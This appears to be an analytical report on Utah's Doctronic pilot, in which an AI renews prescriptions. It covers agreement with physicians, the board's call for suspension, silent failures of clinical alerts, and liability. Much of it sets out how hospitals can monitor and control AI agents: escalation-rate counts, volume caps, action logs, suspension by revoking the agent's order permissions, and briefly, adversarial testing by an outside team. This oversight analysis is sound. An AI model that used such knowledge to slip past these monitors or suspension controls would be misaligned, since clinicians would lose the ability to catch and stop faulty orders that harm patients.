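| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor did not | 43 |
| Both doctors wanted more information | 22 |
| AI escalated, doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results very reasonable. But the second review, which moved the figure from 91% to 97%, could only raise it, because a second doctor saw a case only if the first had objected. Nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved. A fairer test would also send a random sample of those to a second doctor.

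The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests many of the objections reflect ordinary differences of opinion. But the second doctors objected to about a third of the cases that the first doctors had objected to. If the first doctors had objected at random, that share would have been about 9%. So some of those cases probably had a feature that both doctors recognized and the AI did not.

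Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, so they have an interest in the result. The state has since started an outside evaluation, which can address that. A harder problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement can show that the AI's conclusion followed from that information, but not that the information was complete. Suppose a hospital stops a man's blood pressure drug because his kidneys are failing, and he later photographs the old bottle and forgets to mention the change. Surescripts would still list the prescription, the AI would recommend renewal, the doctor would agree, and the case would count as a success. The language model in the NHS evaluation made a similar mistake when it restarted heart drugs that a frail patient had stopped.

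Agreement between the AI and the doctors also doesn't measure patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Such reports depend on someone linking an injury to a renewal, which patients may not do. The state also passed on Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published risk scale and rated no disagreement between the AI and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". It said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, and that an outside team had found potential weaknesses by deliberately attacking the system.

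The agreement lists these measures without setting a pass mark. A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's software will issue first prescriptions for acne, does set one. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the software can advance only with 95% agreement from physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Doctronic would fail that agreement target at 91% or pass it at 97%, depending on how disagreements are counted, so the state should set the counting rule before the data arrive. Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients, and seeing no serious harm among them would still be compatible with an underlying rate of 3%.

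### The dispute over whether to continue

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its 14 members wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to consider whether the dose still fits, whether side effects or new interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that review, they warned, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

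The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. That is a good answer about phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to phases two and three, when the patient may have the drug before any doctor looks at the case. The state later set up a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board with concerns about the pilot and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

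The two sides also disagree about how much patient information an AI needs before it renews a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. It acknowledges that a health record can contain kidney results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and decisions to stop a drug, which a dispensing record doesn't reliably show. It also concedes that this information matters most for long-term conditions, the kind Doctronic's patients have.

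The memorandum still recommends against a strict requirement. An estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so many of the people the pilot is meant to help may have no usable record. Ordinary care often doesn't meet that standard either. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed without the prescriber. The office therefore proposes that Doctronic recommend retrieving the record or having a free video visit, and that it note the reason if a patient declines both.

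The memorandum argues, weakly, that a record would add little because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also calls for new rules for several drugs on the list, and some of those rules require laboratory results.

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before every refill and escalate any "yes"; require current laboratory results; see a doctor at about 90 days and then twice a year |
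| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never renew a short tapering course automatically; for long-term prednisone, see a doctor at 60 days and then quarterly |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

The strongest argument for the pilot is that missed refills also harm people. The memorandum cites estimates that link patients' failure to take their drugs to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If an AI prevents gaps in treatment, requiring a doctor for every renewal also leads to deaths. The size of that benefit is very uncertain, though. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths if both figures were right. But his 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster approval doesn't lower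 the price. The 125,000 figure is also based on an association, and people who skip their drugs may differ in other ways from people who take them. The pilot could provide better evidence by tracking how many days its patients go without their drugs, compared with similar patients who renew the usual way.

### The pilot's status in December 2026

The pilot was still in phase one around August, seven months after its launch. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still covered it alongside the state's newer pilots. The pilot's legal position in December is less clear. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing and was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months. If the state counts from the January announcement instead, the waiver runs until January 2027.

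All of the published results come from draft renewals that a doctor checked first, so they do not show how the system performs when it issues renewals directly, which was the purpose of the pilot.

Utah has nevertheless widened the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. The new pilots range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and they have outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. Starting with outside evaluators is an improvement on Doctronic's pilot, where the state added them after launch.

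### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

An agent that earns its authority in a trial can later become less safe without anyone intending it, as older decision support systems repeatedly have. Wright and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where Bates and colleagues had measured the 55% fall in serious errors (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016).

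One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert identified those patients by an internal code for the drug. Another system then changed the code, but the alert's rule still used the old one. Patients whose records had the old code still triggered the alert, so the number of alerts fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. The fault lasted more than three years, until one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear.

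The other three failures had different causes. A reminder to screen children for lead stopped after somebody accidentally edited its rule. A software upgrade set off large numbers of false alerts. And a fault in an outside drug-classification service led an alert to recommend aspirin or similar drugs for patients who already took one. The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small and preliminary, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, but the problem was clearly not confined to one hospital.

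An alert that stops firing is harder to detect than one that fires wrongly. Doctors may complain about a pointless alert, but when an alert is missing, their screen looks normal. The same probably applies to agents. Staff will notice if an agent starts ordering strange drugs, but they may not notice if it stops ordering potassium tests.

Agents have two main ways to change unnoticed. The comparison below is inferred from how agents work and from what went wrong with alerts.

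| | Model update | Changed data feed |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How the agent responds to the same record | What the agent receives about the same patient |
| Who changes it | The vendor | A laboratory, pharmacy or another software team |
| Example | The agent begins to treat two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate | Potassium results arrive under a new code, and the agent finds none |
| Most useful check | Rerun a private set of test cases before switching | Send fictitious patients through the live connections every day |
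| Weakness of the check | It misses errors that no test case covers | It misses data that the fictitious patients don't have |

A hospital can ask its vendor to announce model updates and keep the old version available. Data feeds are harder to control, because the team that changes a laboratory code may not know that an agent reads it, and a log of model versions wouldn't show the change. If the change makes a potassium result unavailable, a fixed rule that needs it doesn't fire. A language model might flag the missing result, or it might proceed as if the potassium were normal. To avoid relying on the model's response, the hospital can have ordinary software block a drug order when a required result is missing.

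Deliberate adjustments need the same caution as accidental changes. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Suppose tuning lowered the escalation rate from 28% to 20%, which would release 80 more renewals per 1,000 requests. If the software picked those 80 at random from the escalated cases, doctors would have wanted more information in about 55 of them. Good tuning would do much better than random, but only a new round of review before release could show whether it had. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the law professor Michelle Mello calls the wider danger "scope creep": once an organization has accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than it faced at first.

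Simple counts can reveal many of these failures. If an agent handles 700 requests a week and normally escalates 28%, the hospital should expect about 196 escalations. A week with only 140 would be very unlikely by chance. Changes in rare events take longer to detect. If the agent normally escalates one patient a week on a particular drug, chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after three weeks without an escalation. The amiodarone alert also shows why a hospital should compare each count with the previous year's as well as the previous week's, since a slow decline can look normal from one week to the next.

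### One fault, many patients

A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug harms that doctor's patients. An agent with the same fault can harm everyone it treats.

Suppose 1,000 patients with weak kidneys take a certain drug, and 50 doctors treat 20 of them each. Each doctor has a 2% chance of wrongly believing that the usual dose is safe. Now suppose that a single agent treats all 1,000 patients and has the same 2% chance of this fault.

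| | 50 independent doctors | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients given the wrong dose | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that no patient gets it | 36% | 98% |
| Chance that 80 or more patients get it | 2% | 2% |
| Patients affected in those worst cases | Usually 80 | 1,000 |

The average is the same, so a study that compared only average error rates would find no difference. Most hospitals with the agent would see no such errors, which would make the agent look safer than the doctors, but a few hospitals would have disasters. A long record without incidents is therefore less reassuring for one agent than for many separate doctors.

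Uniform errors are also harder to recognize. A pharmacist who sees one doctor ordering twice the dose that everyone else orders has a reason to call, but if every order has the same wrong dose, that dose looks like hospital policy. Hospitals that use the same underlying model could share the error, so comparing them might not expose it either.

Real doctors are not fully independent. They share training, guidelines and software defaults, and Purdue's pain alert reached thousands of them at once. Agents are not perfectly uniform either, since the same model can write different orders for the same patient. Both facts narrow the gap in the table. And having a single source of errors has a real advantage, because one correction can fix an agent everywhere, while changing the habits of 50 doctors can take years. Whether that advantage outweighs the danger depends mostly on how quickly someone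 finds the fault:

**patients affected = patients affected per day × days until someone stops the agent**

A fault that affects ten patients a day would affect about ten people in total if a check found it the next morning, about 300 if a monthly review found it, and about 11,000 if it lasted three years, as the amiodarone fault did.

### What each control costs

Hospitals can use several controls to limit harm from an agent, but each one also reduces the agent's benefit. The table gives the reasoning behind each control. Utah's agreement includes four of them (the drug list, the label, the log and the power to stop), but no study has yet measured how much any of them reduces harm.

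| Control | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of permitted drugs | How badly one wrong order can injure someone | Patients on other drugs wait as before |
| Daily limit on orders | How many patients a fault reaches each day | Delays once the agent reaches the limit |
| Label on every AI order | The time staff need to connect odd orders with one source | Staff may check unlabelled orders less carefully |
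| Log of what the agent read and did | The time needed to find the cause and the other patients affected | Storage, a privacy risk, and people to read it |
| Way to suspend the agent | New orders after someone finds a fault | All of its work returns to staff at once |
| Waiting period before an order takes effect | Doses given before someone can cancel | A delay that could be dangerous for urgent drugs |

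A volume limit alone does not reduce the number of patients an error affects before reviewers are likely to see it. With a 10% sample, 29 patients must be affected for reviewers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, whether the agent treats them in a day or a month. The limit does slow the harm, which gives patients, pharmacists and laboratory staff time to notice it in other ways. It works best with a larger sample. If the hospital caps the agent at 50 orders a day and reviews half of them, five affected patients are enough to give reviewers about a 97% chance of seeing at least one.

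Utah requires AI renewals to be labeled for pharmacists, but the patient's regular doctor may never learn that an AI renewed a drug. Drug Topics (2026) reports the concern that doctors would find out only if they went looking. The regular doctor may be the only person who knows that the patient should have stopped the drug. Sending the doctor a message about each renewal would help, but it would add to an inbox that is probably already full.

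Suspending an agent should take one action in the record system, such as removing its account's permission to write orders. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because the fault may lie in how it handles instructions. Staff also need a list of every order the agent has already released, since suspension does not cancel them. They would have to review those orders before the next doses are due, which is realistic only if someone has planned who will do it.

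A suspension can harm patients too. Utah can end Doctronic's waiver at any time and for any reason. If thousands of people relied on the service by then, many might run out of their drugs before they could get an appointment, and some have no other doctor. A hospital that lets an agent take over most of a task should therefore keep enough trained staff to do it by hand, and have them practice. Keeping those staff reduces the savings, but without them the hospital may hesitate to suspend an agent it has reason to distrust.

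### Orders that cannot be undone

Checking an order after it is written helps only if there is still time to act. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that a renewal almost always reaches the pharmacy within 30 minutes of the start of the conversation. A monthly review would find a wrong renewal after the patient had taken the tablets for days or weeks. For many drugs on Utah's list, that would do little damage, but in a hospital there may be only minutes to cancel an order.

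| Order | Last chance to cancel | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day renewal of a blood pressure tablet | Before the patient collects it, or by phone after that | The effects of tablets already taken |
| CT scan | Before the scan | The radiation dose |
| Enoxaparin injection | Before the injection | Bleeding, since the antidote reverses the drug only partly |
| Concentrated potassium into a vein | Before the infusion starts | A heart rhythm that can be fatal within minutes |
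| Drug that dissolves clots, after a stroke | Before the injection | Permanent damage from bleeding in the brain |
| Stopping a blood thinner | Before the next dose is due | A clot that forms during the gap |

The last row is easy to overlook because cancelling a drug looks cautious and is easy to reverse in the record. But the patient can't get the missed doses back, so an agent with permission to stop orders needs limits just as much as one that starts them.

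Utah expands authority by number of patients, so after 1,250 patients every drug on the list moves to the same light review. A hospital could instead set the level of review for each type of order by how long staff have to catch and reverse a mistake and how bad the result could be. It might let an agent release a routine cholesterol test for tomorrow morning, hold a renewal for a few hours so a pharmacist can look at it, and require a doctor's signature for intravenous potassium however well the agent has performed.

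Urgent drugs don't fit this scheme neatly. An antibiotic for sepsis can cause a fatal allergic reaction, which is a reason to review the order first, but waiting for review can also be fatal, as the deaths in Pittsburgh suggest. An agent can prepare the order in advance and alert the nearest doctor. The hospital also needs a way to order urgent drugs without the agent.

### Who answers for an order

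A doctor who signs a draft order is normally responsible for it. Direct orders have no signing doctor, and Utah's agreement shows how responsibility can become unclear. State law requires a license to prescribe, but Utah agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for these renewals. Each renewal can still carry a doctor's name, and the state also agreed not to discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber and never dealt with the patient. The "requester" on such an order may therefore be someone who has never seen it.

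The agreement does not take away an injured patient's right to sue, but it is uncertain who would lose such a case. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a signing doctor, mostly because nobody had brought them the question. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service stated that it could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.

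Utah can waive only its own rules, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates some medical software as a device under federal law. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains which software falls outside that regulation. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional's decision and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A tool that drafts orders for a doctor might meet these conditions, depending on its design. A tool that releases orders by itself probably does not, because it gives no professional a recommendation to review. The federal rules have had little practical effect in Utah so far, because the FDA has signaled that it does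 not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill would not settle who pays when a prescription injures someone, and it lapses unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January 2027. Another bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The American Medical Association published its own framework in October 2026, but the framework binds a vendor or hospital only if a law, regulator or contract adopts it.

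Utah is considering several permanent arrangements. An AI could work under a doctor's supervision, as some other clinicians do. It could earn a license after an FDA evaluation and a monitored "digital residency". The state could also require evidence from clinical trials, or oversee each system throughout its use. Licensing is awkward for an agent because, unlike a doctor who has passed an exam, it can become a different system overnight if the vendor replaces its model. Any license would have to cover a particular version and list of orders, and lapse when either changed.

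Until lawmakers or courts decide, a hospital has to settle the question in its own contracts and policies. It can name a clinician responsible for each type of order the agent may release, and give that clinician time to review samples and the power to suspend the agent. Otherwise, the clinician would be blamed for harm they had no means of preventing. The hospital can also refuse terms that leave the vendor with no liability for its own faults.
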